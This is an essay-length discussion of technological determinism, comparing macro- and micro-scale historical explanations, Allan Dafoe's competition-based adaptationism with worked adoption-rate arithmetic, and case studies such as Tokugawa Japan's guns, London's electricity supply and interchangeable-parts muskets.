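### Three explanations

Historians working at the macro scale may leave out the people who made the choices. The sentence "Automation moved control from the shop floor to the office" is true of American metalworking, but it omits the air force. *Theorizing Modernity and Technology* (Brey, 2003) quotes Misa's suggestion that such omissions lead to determinism because macro theorists tend to assume that people acted rationally, or that their actions served some function, where a micro historian would find out what they wanted.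 If everyone is assumed to be rational, only technology and prices are left to explain a change.

Leaving decision-makers out of a history does no harm when others in their position would have done the same, so determinism is not always a storytelling error that historians can correct by putting those people back. The omission matters when a different choice would have changed the result at the level of detail the historian is describing. If James had never visited Lancaster, the town might have had fewer cotton mills, but there would still have been plenty in the Northeast. If the air force had paid for record-playback lathes, it is much less clear that planning would have moved to the office when it did.

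Micro historians may also stop watching too soon. Suppose that 2 percent of the workshops that keep an old method close each year because of it. A historian who follows one such workshop for five years has a 90 percent chance of seeing it survive. She will probably report, correctly, that its owner and workers resisted the new machine. After a century, only about 13 percent of such workshops would be left. Even a historian who followed a workshop that closed might blame the founder's death or a bad strike, because no single closure would look like part of a trend.

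In *Playing with Scales*, his 2019 essay on the methods of microhistory, the economic historian Jan de Vries asks whether the human agency that historians recover from small studies is "simply an illusion of small scale". On this view, the owner's choices are real, but they are temporary exceptions, and people in one workshop can delay a change but not prevent it. The argument is easy to abuse, since a determinist can answer any case of successful resistance by telling the historian to wait longer. It is testable only if the determinist says in advance what the pressure is and roughly how long it takes to work. For example, he might predict that plants with strong unions will lose their machinist-controlled tools within thirty years, and he would be wrong if they still had them after forty.

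Finally, different processes may really operate at different scales. Brey takes an example from the historian Paul Edwards, who argues that people in modern societies deal with one another largely through infrastructures such as energy networks, communications and banking. Researchers can best study these systems at the macro scale. A family can choose freely between a gas cooker and an electric one, but only if a gas main runs under the street, and engineers planned the mains for thousands of families at once. A historian of kitchens would find families making choices, while a historian of gas supply would find that the layout of the mains determined which families had a choice. Both would be right. Dafoe takes roughly this position, that constructivists and determinists can each be right at their own scale.

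Unlike the others, this explanation implies that people who want a different outcome have to act at the scale where the process operates. A family that dislikes gas, for example, should argue about the gas mains as well as its own cooker. But a historian who says that a process operates at the macro scale should be able to describe it, as Edwards can describe a power grid. If her only evidence is that she has not found the people responsible, she may have left them out of her account.

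### Larger, longer or vaguer?

All three explanations take the meaning of "macro" and "micro" for granted. Brey thinks confusion about these terms is one reason scholars find the two levels so hard to connect. He calls connecting them one of the great unsolved problems in social science and says there is no recipe for it. People use "macro" to mean both larger and more abstract. One thing is larger than another if it contains the other as a part, as a market contains firms. One description is more abstract than another if it is more general, as "parent" is more general than "mother". Size and abstraction often go together, but not always. "The modern self" is small and abstract, while the locations of the world's capital cities in 2001 are spread over the globe and concrete.

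The difference between abstraction and size matters for determinism, because a more abstract description can make an outcome look inevitable even when the object stays the same size. "Engineers will find a way to run machine tools automatically" was a fairly safe prediction in 1946, when two methods were about to become available and either would have made it true. "Programmers in an office will run machine tools through a five-axis language that the air force chose" would have been a reckless one. Both predictions concern the same industry in the same country, but the first is so loose that many different histories would make it true.

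Chandler's account is large in both senses. It covers the whole Northeast, including Lancaster, and its category "the factory" includes cotton mills, rifle works and ironworks. Suppose a historian counted factories and found that cheap anthracite made them more common across the region. She would have learned something definite about a large region, and it might surprise people. If she had found only that steam power led to "larger-scale production" of some kind, she would have learned much less, since almost any industrial history would fit that description. A scale-dependent determinist should therefore say whether he is predicting a measurable fact about a large population or only a general type of society.

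Accounts also differ in duration, which Brey's distinction leaves out. APT held back simpler languages for a decade, which is most of an engineer's early career but hardly shows in a history of two centuries of industry. Hughes's idea of momentum makes determinism depend on a system's age, whereas Misa was mainly concerned with how much a historian takes in at once. A long but narrow study, such as a history of one mill over a hundred years, would be the best test of whether micro accounts cover too short a time.

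Brey also complains that theorists of modern society write about technology as a single thing and make generalisations meant to cover both nuclear power and dental equipment. The same problem arises with AI, which Technology and Society calls an umbrella term for a cluster of digital technologies. It also arises in arguments about AI in which the actors are unnamed "companies" and "states".

Brey also criticizes micro studies. Pinch and Bijker explained the high-wheeled bicycle partly by the young men who found it exciting. Brey argues that to understand why they did, we probably need an account of masculine culture in late nineteenth-century England, which a study of a few groups of cyclists can't supply. In his view, macro structures always limit what people do but don't determine it. He therefore asks scholars to connect the micro and macro levels, and he classifies the ways of doing so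 by whether the levels differ in size or in abstraction.

A researcher can bridge a gap of size by explaining a market through the people who trade in it, or one firm's behaviour through a larger change that includes the firm. She can bridge a gap of abstraction by applying a theory of bureaucracy to a particular health regulator, or by comparing several kinds of business network to learn about such networks in general. Brey gives the example of Paul Rosen, who did some of this when he studied why manufacturers kept changing the design of mountain bikes. Rosen drew on the geographer David Harvey's theory that capitalism moved from standardised mass production to more flexible methods around 1970. He treated the changing designs as firms' attempts to make their products distinctive, and the advertisements as part of the wider economy that Harvey described. To connect the bikes to that economy,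 he had to describe the cycle industry and its advertising at several levels in between.

### The scale in between

In his chapter for the 1994 collection, Misa argued that macro-scale claims fail when examined closely, but that large trends and the social consequences of technology cannot be seen from close up. He also recommended an intermediate scale, the meso scale, which covers institutions "between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state". Werle's *An Institutional Approach to Technology* (1998) lists manufacturers' organisations, consulting engineers, investment banks and bodies that set technical standards as examples.

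Institutions like these are useful to study because particular people in them make decisions that thousands of others then have to live with. The Aircraft Industries Association's committee on numerical control, for example, worked with the air force to make APT the industry standard. Programmers in aircraft plants then had to accept the committee's choice as part of the job. A historian would miss that choice by studying only the plant, where the technology appeared to be imposed from outside, or only the national trend, which showed automation advancing. Some of Noble's best evidence comes from the meso scale, although his subject is the relation between managers and workers.

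Werle describes two standards for electronic mail, adopted in 1988 by the International Telecommunications Union and the International Standardization Organization. Most of their features were identical, but they differed over types of e-mail domain and how to organise international traffic. Werle attributes the differences to who belonged to each body. National post and telephone administrations, most of which still had monopolies, held the majority in the first, while computer manufacturers, software firms and universities predominated in the second. The shared features aren't necessarily all due to the technology, since committees can copy or negotiate with one another.

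The meso scale does not remove the original difficulty. To explain why telephone monopolies wanted one arrangement and software firms another, a historian still has to look up to national law or down to individual engineers. Brey also objects that two or even three levels are too few. Between a society and an employee there may be a market, a company, a unit of the company and a division of that unit, so "meso" covers many different levels.

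Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, argued more generally that scholars who work at different scales get contradictory results, and asked what they can say about technology if their findings follow from how they framed the question. He proposed inquiries at several scales at once, in which researchers state which scale they are using and work out how to move from one to another.

De Vries is sceptical of moves like this. He calls historians' claim that they can zoom in and out a fantasy, because it assumes that they are looking at the same thing in more or less detail. Microhistorians choose subjects that are vivid or exceptional, and do not design their studies to be combined into a larger account. He makes an exception for true case studies, in which the researcher uses a theory to decide what to compare. Several accounts of how national central banks responded to the same financial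 crisis can be combined, because each one answers the same question under different conditions.

Winpenny's work on Lancaster is already close to a case study in this sense, since he used the town to test Chandler's claim. One town is too few, but the census covered other places, so a historian could choose ten, some near the anthracite mines and others far away, and compare their fuel costs and number of factories. If fuel was a tiny expense everywhere and factories were no more common near the mines, that would count against Chandler's explanation. If factories clustered near the mines even though fuel was a tiny expense, the historian would have to look for anthracite's effect outside individual factories' accounts, perhaps in the price of iron.

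## How can free choices add up to a fixed direction?

A determinist who works at the scale of whole societies has to name a process that acts on them while leaving individual people as free as the micro historians find them. Dafoe tried to name one in *On Technological Determinism*. His theory, military-economic adaptationism, starts from competition. Groups can arrange their work, government and army in many ways, but some arrangements bring in more money, land and soldiers than others. Over time, the groups that use those arrangements grow, and the rest copy them or shrink.

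In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained why he had wanted such a theory. He thought the simplest account of history, as the sum of what everyone tries to do, left too much unexplained. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their pre-war growth paths less than a decade after the Second World War devastated them. Some long trends also ran against people's interests. The typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed low until the Industrial Revolution, yet farming spread across most of the world. Its spread is hard to explain as people getting what they aimed for, and easier to explain if farming peoples grew more numerous than their neighbours and took over the land.

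### Three conditions and three results

The theory applies when three conditions hold. Groups must compete intensely for a long time, technology must make new arrangements of people and equipment possible, and some of those arrangements must compete better than the old ones.

Suppose several neighbouring kingdoms learn to cast cannon. Cannon are expensive, so a king who wants many of them needs regular taxes and paid officials to collect them. One king sets up a tax office, buys more guns than his neighbour and takes a province from him. Officials now collect taxes in that province too. A third king, who has lost nothing yet, hears about this and hires tax collectors. Two centuries later most of the kingdoms have far more officials than they started with, although no king wanted officials to spread across the continent.

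The story contains the three results that Dafoe expects when his conditions hold. Winning arrangements spread at the expense of others, as the tax office did when the border moved. Groups adapt, as the third king did. These changes produce long trends in whatever the competition rewards. If any of the conditions is missing, the results do not follow. If the kingdoms had been on islands too far apart to attack one another, a king without a tax office could have kept his old ways and his province. If cannon had been cheap enough for any village to cast, they would have given no advantage to kings with officials.

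Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of a more general one he calls sociotechnical selectionism. In the general theory, anything that makes some arrangements spread and others die out can do the selecting, including law, fashion and religious belief. Pinch and Bijker's cyclists fit it too, since the air-filled tyre spread once racing men decided they wanted it. Constructivist and determinist accounts differ over what does the selecting. The outcome depends on a few social groups when their tastes do the selecting, but the groups involved have less say when armies and prices do.

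### Starting from 1 percent

A small advantage can fix the direction of a whole industry. Suppose that firms using a new method produce 1 percent of an industry's output, so the ratio of their output to everyone else's is 1 to 99. Suppose also that this ratio grows by a constant factor each year. That factor depends only on how fast the adopters' output grows relative to the other firms'. It would be 1.05 if the adopters' output grew by 5 percent a year while the others' stayed the same. It would also be about 1.05 if the adopters' output shrank by 1 percent a year and the others' by 5.7 percent.

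Adopters make up half of the industry when the odds are 1 to 1, so the odds have to multiply by 99. This takes ln 99 / ln(factor) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 94 years with a factor of 1.05 and about 25 years with a factor of 1.20.

| Yearly factor | Years to 10 percent | Years to 50 percent | Years to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | never | never | never |
| 1.05 | 49 | 94 | 139 |
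| 1.20 | 13 | 25 | 37 |

The formula needs only the starting share and the factor, so we don't need to know which firms will adopt. If the industry has 10,000 firms of equal size, the first hundred adopters make up 1% of it, whether they are the firms with the youngest owners or the ones whose owners happened to meet a salesman. Each owner decides for himself, and a biographer could explain every decision without mentioning competition.

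The factor depends on the rules under which the firms compete. If a government taxes the new method enough that adopters grow no faster than other firms, the factor is 1.00 and the adopters stay at 1 percent for as long as the tax lasts. A weaker tax that cut the factor from 1.20 to 1.05 would not change the eventual outcome, but it would delay the halfway point from year 25 to year 94, which may be the only difference that matters to the people running the industry at the time.

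The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same for decades, although in practice it often fades as the early adopters' rivals catch up or the method's side effects become clear. It also assumes that firms never abandon the method, that no third method beats both, and that non-adopters do nothing to defend themselves, such as cutting wages. The industry also has to be large enough for luck to average out. If it has only a hundred firms, the 1 percent is a single firm, and the method may disappear because that firm fails for an unrelated reason.

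An S-shaped adoption curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, is poor evidence that a new method was better. If firms only copied their neighbours, and were more likely to do so as more neighbours adopted, even a useless method would spread along nearly the same curve. To show that competition played a part, a historian has to measure the method's advantage separately, for example by comparing the growth or survival of similar firms with and without it.

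### Adapting before defeat

The formula leaves out firms that switch of their own accord. Dafoe thinks much of the effect of competition comes from groups like these, which adapt before anyone has beaten them. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he credits to a historian of aviation. An aircraft designer tests model wings in a wind tunnel, which stands in for the sky, so she can reject bad designs at much less cost than by building wings and watching them crash. In the same way, a general staff studies other countries' wars and a company studies a rival's prices, and both make changes that a defeat would otherwise have forced on them.

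Switching for fear of losing can spread a technology much faster than selection by failure. Suppose adopters have 1 percent of an industry and competition never closes a firm or moves a customer. If 5 percent of the remaining non-adopters switch every year because they expect to lose otherwise, adopters pass half in just over 13 years, compared with 94 years under selection by failure at a factor of 1.05. A historian would find no bankruptcies in those 13 years and might reasonably conclude that competition had nothing to do with the change.

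Owners might also have switched because a consultant told them to, or because the new method was fashionable. Dafoe acknowledged this methodological problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that when people have absorbed a threat, one can equally well attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. But the two explanations imply different behaviour when the threat goes away. A firm with a secure monopoly should be slow to switch if owners are driven by fear of their rivals, but as keen as any other firm if they are following a fashion.

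Leaders' speeches are limited evidence of vicarious selection, because a ruler who wants to force through an unpopular programme has every reason to talk about foreign threats, whether or not he believes in them. In 1931 Stalin told an audience that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." The speech is good evidence that he expected the argument to work on his audience, but weaker evidence of why he chose to industrialise so quickly.

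Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, questioned how much military competition still shapes choices in a country like Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Nobody there designs a city or a housing policy out of fear that France will invade. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but he thought it still had some force, because a claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary can still move a government to reform. Competition does seem to influence defence, energy and some industrial policy. It is harder to see how it constrains housing, and the theory gives no reason to expect a fixed direction in parts of life that competition doesn't reach.

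### Who decides what counts as winning

Dafoe ranks kinds of competition by how much they constrain people, with military rivalry between strangers at the top and a well-regulated market, where law and taste set the rules, at the bottom. A baker in a modern city competes hard with other bakers, but legislators have decided what she may put in the bread and how long her staff may work, and her customers prefer sourdough. If citizens change the law or their tastes, a different sort of bakery will win. Two peoples who meet for the first time on a battlefield have no common legislature and no shared idea of what would be unfair, so the stronger army wins and the losers have no way to change what counts as strength.

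The ranking concerns how much choice people have over what wins, not how quickly they suffer for a mistake. The baker finds out within weeks if nobody wants her bread. Wars are rare, as Dafoe points out, so an army may keep an obsolete weapon through fifty years of peace without consequence. Military competition leaves people free for a long period, but that freedom may end very suddenly. The market makes frequent small corrections towards a target that people have partly chosen.

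Competition also takes place at several levels at once. In the interview Dafoe described circles of selection, with local and psychological influences at the lowest level, culture above them, and military and economic competition higher still. In his thesis he put the natural environment at the top, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil. A person who invents a new kind of art can do as she likes until she wants it to spread everywhere. Then she needs money, and perhaps the tolerance of other groups, so she faces selection at the next level up.

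A national law can stop a change in a country that doesn't trade, but in an open market it may only delay it. Take two countries of equal size, each with 1 percent of its output from adopters. The first country cancels its adopters' advantage with a tax. In the second, adopters' output grows by a factor of 1.20 a year relative to everyone else's, at home and abroad. If the countries don't trade, the tax works indefinitely. If they share one open market, the second country's adopters start with half a percent of the combined output and reach 50 percent after about 29 years. Without the tax, adopters in the two countries together would have reached 50 percent in about 25 years, so the tax delays the change by about four years. By then, the first country's share of the combined output has fallen from half to about a quarter.

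A tariff would change the result, and so would a treaty under which both countries taxed the method. The tax fails in this example because the two countries compete with each other and neither can legislate for both. The example doesn't show that a rule covering all the competitors would fail.

### Does more rivalry speed up adoption?

If Dafoe is right about his first condition, technology should spread faster when states compete harder. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a similar prediction. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and measured how fast the number of units per person grew each year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after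 the arrival of the telephone would not appear to be falling behind.

Milner and Solstad measured rivalry indirectly, by how evenly power was spread among states. They used a standard index that combines each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is high when a few states hold most of these. Milner and Solstad expect less competition then, because weaker states have little hope of catching up and strong ones have little to fear. In an appendix, they report that periods when power was less concentrated had more wars and more military spending.

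They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. When the index was one standard deviation below its average, expected growth in units per person rose from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the higher rate, a country doubles its telephones per person in 12 to 13 years instead of 16 to 17. The effect was larger than those of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was.

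In this explanation, governments can choose. Old firms lobby against a new technology, consumers lobby for it, and the government sets a level of support, s, between 0 (blocking it) and 1. In the simplest case, the government picks the s that makes 3V(s) + F(s) + C(s) as large as possible. V is what each party can expect from disputes with other states, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all lose if their country loses a dispute. F is the old firms' domestic interest, which falls as s rises, and C is the consumers' domestic interest, which rises with s. When there is little rivalry abroad, the old firms may largely get their way. More rivalry makes V rise more steeply with s, so the best choice of s goes up. A government can still refuse the technology, but it loses more by doing so.

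This is a conditional determinism whose condition has been measured, but the evidence has limits. Concentration changes slowly, so two centuries contain only a few independent episodes, despite the thousands of observations Milner and Solstad collected on technologies such as telephones and tractors. They also found that changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption. That makes it less likely that adoption caused the shift in power, but a third factor, such as the state of world trade, could have moved both. In the main analysis, concentration and the other variables together accounted for about 9 percent of the variation across countries, technologies and years. When Milner and Solstad averaged each year over the whole world, their measures of concentration alone accounted for roughly 20 to 50 percent of the variation in pace. The pressure is therefore easy to see in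 the world average but nearly invisible in any one country's tractor purchases, as we should expect if Dafoe is right about scale.

The study also concerns only how fast technologies spread. A country can double its telephones in 12 years without changing its form of government or family life to suit them, and Dafoe needs such changes to occur for the effects claim to hold. Dafoe later addressed this step with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel in a 2024 article on how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

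### Molecules, drivers and tides

Dafoe offers analogies to show that large-scale order is compatible with small-scale disorder. Nobody can predict where a particular gas molecule will be in a minute, but a physicist can predict the pressure in the tank very precisely. Similarly, drivers choose when to leave home and which road to take, yet the jam still forms at the same junction at half past eight.

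The gas analogy works for adding up adoption decisions, where the total doesn't depend on who the adopters are. But people, unlike molecules, can learn the theory and agree to act otherwise. If all the owners in an industry learn that a new method will leave each of them spending more for the same sales, they can ask for a law against it or sign an agreement, and the prediction will be wrong because they believed it. Milner and Solstad mention a similar case, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology, despite their fierce rivalry. Having only two parties probably made cooperation easier.

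Drivers are closer to people in a competition, because they respond to one another and to the rules. Suppose a road carries 4,000 cars an hour and 5,000 drivers want to use it between eight and nine. At nine, 1,000 cars are still waiting, and they take another quarter of an hour to clear. A driver who stays at home to help others shortens the queue by one car, but someone else may take her place if word gets round that the road is a little clearer. Dafoe means this sort of thing when he says that a system can push back against effort. But if the city charges for the road at rush hour and 1,000 drivers travel later, the queue disappears. The analogy supports his view that individual choice does little against a structure, but it also shows how drivers can change the structure when they act together through someone who can set a price.

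Knowing the theory can also make it come true. A minister who has learned that backward states don't survive will rush to adopt whatever his rivals are building, and when they see this, they will rush too. Gas molecules don't react to theories about them. This knowledge can weaken or strengthen the pressure to adopt, depending on whether the rivals can trust one another to hold back, which usually requires being able to check that they are.

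In the interview, Dafoe used a third comparison to answer critics who reject large patterns that have no known mechanism. In it, some scientists explain waves by wind and others by stones thrown into the water. Another scientist has noticed that, all over the world, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. She can't explain how the Moon does it, and the others laugh at her, but she is right. The comparison is fair as a warning against dismissing a pattern too early. But tides can be observed twice a day on thousands of beaches, whereas there is only one world history, and many of the patterns in it could be accidents.

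### The door that technology opens

The most quoted image on the other side of the argument comes from the medieval historian Lynn White. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) he asked why mounted knights, and the feudal system that supported them, appeared among the Franks in the eighth century. Heinrich Brunner had earlier traced both to the battle of Poitiers in 732, where the Frankish leader Charles Martel drove off mounted Muslim raiders. White showed that Martel had started taking Church land to give to mounted warriors before the battle. He proposed that the cause was the stirrup, then new in Europe, which let an armoured rider lean into his lance without being thrown.

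Critics accused White of saying that the stirrup had produced feudalism, though he had taken care not to. He called the stirrup a catalyst that had this effect only under the conditions already present in Frankish society, and he wrote that a new technology merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter.

Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, took up the open-door image in *War and Technology* (2009) because it leaves room for human decisions. He added that people decide whether to open the door as well as whether to walk through it, and that the two decisions are often connected. Armies hire engineers to develop technologies they already want, and engineers who have developed one look for customers. Roland thinks that technology changes warfare more than any other outside force does, but that it never determines how people will fight or who will win. In *Is military technology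 deterministic?* (2020), he went further and concluded that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

Dafoe replies that technology may only open the door, but military and economic competition "drags us through", because groups that don't adopt a technology lose resources to groups that do.

Roland and Dafoe disagree less than they seem to. Roland admits that the social system around a weapon can sustain itself, and that its members may end up in situations they would never have chosen and that do not serve their interests. He attributes this to political and economic circumstances, not to the technology. Dafoe could accept this, since competition is also a social circumstance. They disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of choice when every option but one ends in defeat. Roland holds that people can always resist the forces around them. That is true of any one person or government,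 but a government that resists may not survive, and the pattern historians see afterwards consists of those that adopted the technology.

Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that military historians can fall into determinist analysis without saying so, and Roland's account of the chariot comes near it. When chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states there either adopted them or stopped competing in wars with other states. This closely matches Dafoe's theory. The Egyptians and Hittites brought an estimated 5,000 chariots to Kadesh in 1275 BCE. But within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, and Roland concludes that its apparent determinism had disappeared.

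The end of the chariot is consistent with adaptationism, which holds that an arrangement should last only as long as it wins. But historians do not know why the chariot stopped winning. Roland lists as possible reasons iron weapons that let foot soldiers stand up to chariots, new infantry tactics, the wars and migrations around 1200 BCE, and states that had bankrupted themselves buying horses. Dafoe's theory could be consistent with any of these, and if so, the end of the chariot is not evidence for it.

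The same trouble arises with Roland's example of aircraft between the world wars. Britain and the United States, separated from their enemies by water, built long-range bombers, while the continental powers concentrated on fighters for nearby battlefields. Roland offers this as proof that the same technology can lead to different outcomes. Dafoe could say that each country had adapted to the war it expected. Both readings fit, but the adaptationist one would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict from geography which countries would build bombers.

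Dafoe has warned about this weakness himself. Biologists use the phrase "just so stories", from Kipling's tales such as how the leopard got his spots, for explanations that find a use for every feature of an animal and then present the use as the cause. A historian can make the same mistake with any institution that has survived, for example by assuming that the samurai lasted for centuries because they were useful and vanished because they no longer were.

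The theory's conditions are the first safeguard, because a historian can check, without looking at who survived, whether competition was intense and whether a new arrangement did better. The second is Dafoe's choice of cases. He told 80,000 Hours that steady trends were not enough to test the theory, so he looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what military and economic competition rewarded, and chose Japan. He thinks few cases are this clear, because most societies copy stronger neighbours partly out of fear and partly out of admiration, and historians cannot tell how much of the change each motive caused.

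## What happened when the conditions changed?

If Dafoe is right about competition, people should find it easier to refuse a technology that gives an advantage while their rivals are weak or absent, and harder once rivals return. Japan is a good test because it experienced both situations.

From the late fifteenth century, Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, fought one another for more than a hundred years. Matchlock guns, fired with a smouldering cord, reached them in the 1540s. By the 1590s gunners made up about 30 percent of Japan's armies (Galindo García 2026, *Tools and regalia*). Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family defeated its last great rivals in 1615 and put down a large peasant uprising in 1638, then ruled in peace for about two centuries.

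Europe and Japan went through similar military changes in the sixteenth century, and Morillo (1995) compared them in *Guns and Government* to ask whether guns were the cause. Comparing them from 1615 onwards can also test Dafoe's first condition, because Europe's states kept fighting one another while Japan's lords stopped.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote the best-known account, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). As Kirkus Reviews summarised it that year, Japanese gunsmiths soon improved on the European gun, which had proved superior to the sword by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns until American warships arrived in 1853. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists the reasons Perrin gave for this change. The Japanese wanted to recover a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought the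 country too strong to invade, and people despised Western culture, which they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. Perrin, who had served in the Korean War, offered the episode as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan have rejected much of Perrin's account. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) reports their findings from local records. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 guns among the villagers in major parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, when Perrin thought they were disappearing. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors had 200. Villagers used the guns to shoot boar and deer that ate their crops. Perrin quoted an American naval officer who landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1855 and thought its people hardly knew how to use a gun, but the officer's impression of one island is weak evidence against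 village registers.

The warriors kept their guns too. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes matchlocks in weddings, funerals and the processions of lords and shoguns. Schools taught marksmanship as a martial art, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that samurai thought guns were beneath them.

Even the production figures are uncertain. According to the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the government had a standing order in 1673 for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García gives the same two numbers, but as the total output of the official gunsmiths at Nagahama between 1625 and 1673. The blog post's version implies about 190 guns a year, and Galindo García's implies about eight. Neither includes Sakai, the other main centre, where gunsmiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, fifteen years after the last serious fighting.

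Japanese guns did stop improving. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it remained only a diplomatic gift or an object of study. Meanwhile, European armies adopted the flintlock and then the percussion lock. The claim that improvement stopped is narrower than Perrin's, but it is enough for Dafoe, whose theory is about what competition forces people to adopt and doesn't require them to abandon it when the competition ends.

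Historians disagree about why guns stopped improving. The blog post quotes Conrad Totman, who wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate ended gun development deliberately. From 1607 the shogunate authorised gun production only in Nagahama and had to approve every order. Later it paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns.

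The two explanations are hard to separate, because the shogunate also kept the peace. Lords had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, and guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched travellers for guns. A lord who secretly bought better weapons could have used them only in a war against the shogun. The lord of Sendai did set up a hidden gun works, which operated until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land, transport and tourism, but the restraint survived because he never got the chance to benefit from it.

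Lords and villagers also showed restraint even though both had guns. Protesting villagers fired guns as signals but not at people, and lords generally did not fire on them. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement, which both sides rarely broke. Lords kept to it largely because they feared losing their legitimacy, though the shogunate also threatened to punish them. Perrin would have found a closer parallel to nuclear weapons here, since nuclear states also keep weapons that they refrain from using.

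### Rearming after 1853

Foreign pressure on Japan returned before the American ships arrived. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42), Japanese gunners began to teach Western infantry tactics, drilling musketeers in ranks. This was vicarious selection in Dafoe's sense, since they were learning from China's defeat.

According to Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 muskets at its Yushima armoury. By 1861 contractors had made 8,000 on a Dutch pattern of 1845, but the design was already out of date. In a trial published by the English gunmaker W. W. Greener, twenty men fired ten shots each at a target 400 yards away. They hit it 9 times out of 200 with muskets of the same general type and 105 times with the new Minié rifles. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful southern domain, watched an 11-year-old boy with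 an American breech-loading rifle outshoot a master of the matchlock at 200 yards. Satsuma bought nearly 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868.

The rifles changed who fought as well as the tactics. A warrior who had trained with sword and spear since childhood had little advantage over a farmer with a few months' drill and a Minié rifle. Between 1862 and 1867 the shogunate turned its archers and spearmen into riflemen and recruited conscripts, who came to make up half its forces. Satsuma and its ally Choshu overthrew the shogunate in the war of 1868–9, and in 1873 the new government introduced universal conscription, so fighting was no longer the privilege of a hereditary class. Dafoe needs changes of this kind to support the effects claim, and these took about twenty years.

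Historians are surer of the sequence of events than of the motives. *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev 2024) stresses foreign pressure, and Japan did open its ports against its will. But Satsuma bought most of its rifles to fight other Japanese. The shogunate was too poor to rearm the country itself, so it had to let the lords arm, though it knew they might become too strong to control. Its restrictions on arms had covered every competitor inside Japan but not the Americans, and responding to the Americans meant giving up those restrictions. Conscription also suited men who wanted a strong central state for its own sake, and nobody knows how many of them would have wanted it without foreign gunboats.

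### London's seventy power stations

British electricity supply is a milder case, in which the people who held back suffered financial losses rather than military defeat. Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the growth of electricity systems in Chicago, Berlin and London. By the early twentieth century, engineers in all three cities knew that a few large, linked stations produced cheaper electricity than many small ones. Chicago built such a system, while London, just before the First World War, had about 65 electricity suppliers and 70 generating stations running at ten different frequencies.

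Hughes's explanation is political. Parliament had given local authorities the right to run electricity supply themselves or to buy out private companies after a fixed period, 21 years at first and 42 from 1888. London's many local authorities valued that control and didn't want to hand it to one large firm. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz asked Parliament for powers to supply the city from a few big stations, but his bill failed. Ignorance can't explain this, because Merz's company was building one of the largest linked systems in Europe around Newcastle, where it sold power to shipyards and factories.

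The small suppliers could hold out because each had a legal monopoly in its own district. A London borough that generated expensive electricity did not lose customers to Chicago, although a factory owner who bought that electricity might lose customers to factories there.

During the war, munitions factories needed more power than the local stations could provide and coal was short, so the government pressed neighbouring suppliers to connect their systems. Official committees then proposed a national reorganisation. But an Act of 1919 created commissioners who could only encourage suppliers to cooperate, and few did. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board with the money and powers to build a national grid, most of which was working by the mid-1930s.

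The war alone did not join up the system. It showed that linking stations was possible and left behind plans and experienced officials, but the decision came in peacetime, when ministers were worried about the costs of British industry. The institutional history is well documented, but it is less certain that competition was the decisive cause. Demand for electricity was also growing quickly and long-distance transmission was improving, and either might have brought the small stations together without a war. Competitive pressure also did not determine who would own the system, since Britain put its grid under a public board while Chicago's was private.

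### Muskets with interchangeable parts

The history of interchangeable parts fits the theory less well. In 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, visited the gunsmith Honoré Blanc and assembled several musket locks from parts picked at random. The French government supported Blanc's method and then dropped it in the early 1800s. In the same decade the British navy installed machines at Portsmouth that made pulley blocks in uniform sizes, but few other British manufacturers did the same. The method became established in the United States, at the government armouries in Springfield and Harpers Ferry. Heilbroner used this contrast to show that technical progress responds to rewards.

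Napoleon's France abandoned the method while it was fighting most of Europe. The United States developed it mainly in the decades after 1815, when no great power was threatening to invade. If military competition pushes states towards new techniques, we would expect the opposite.

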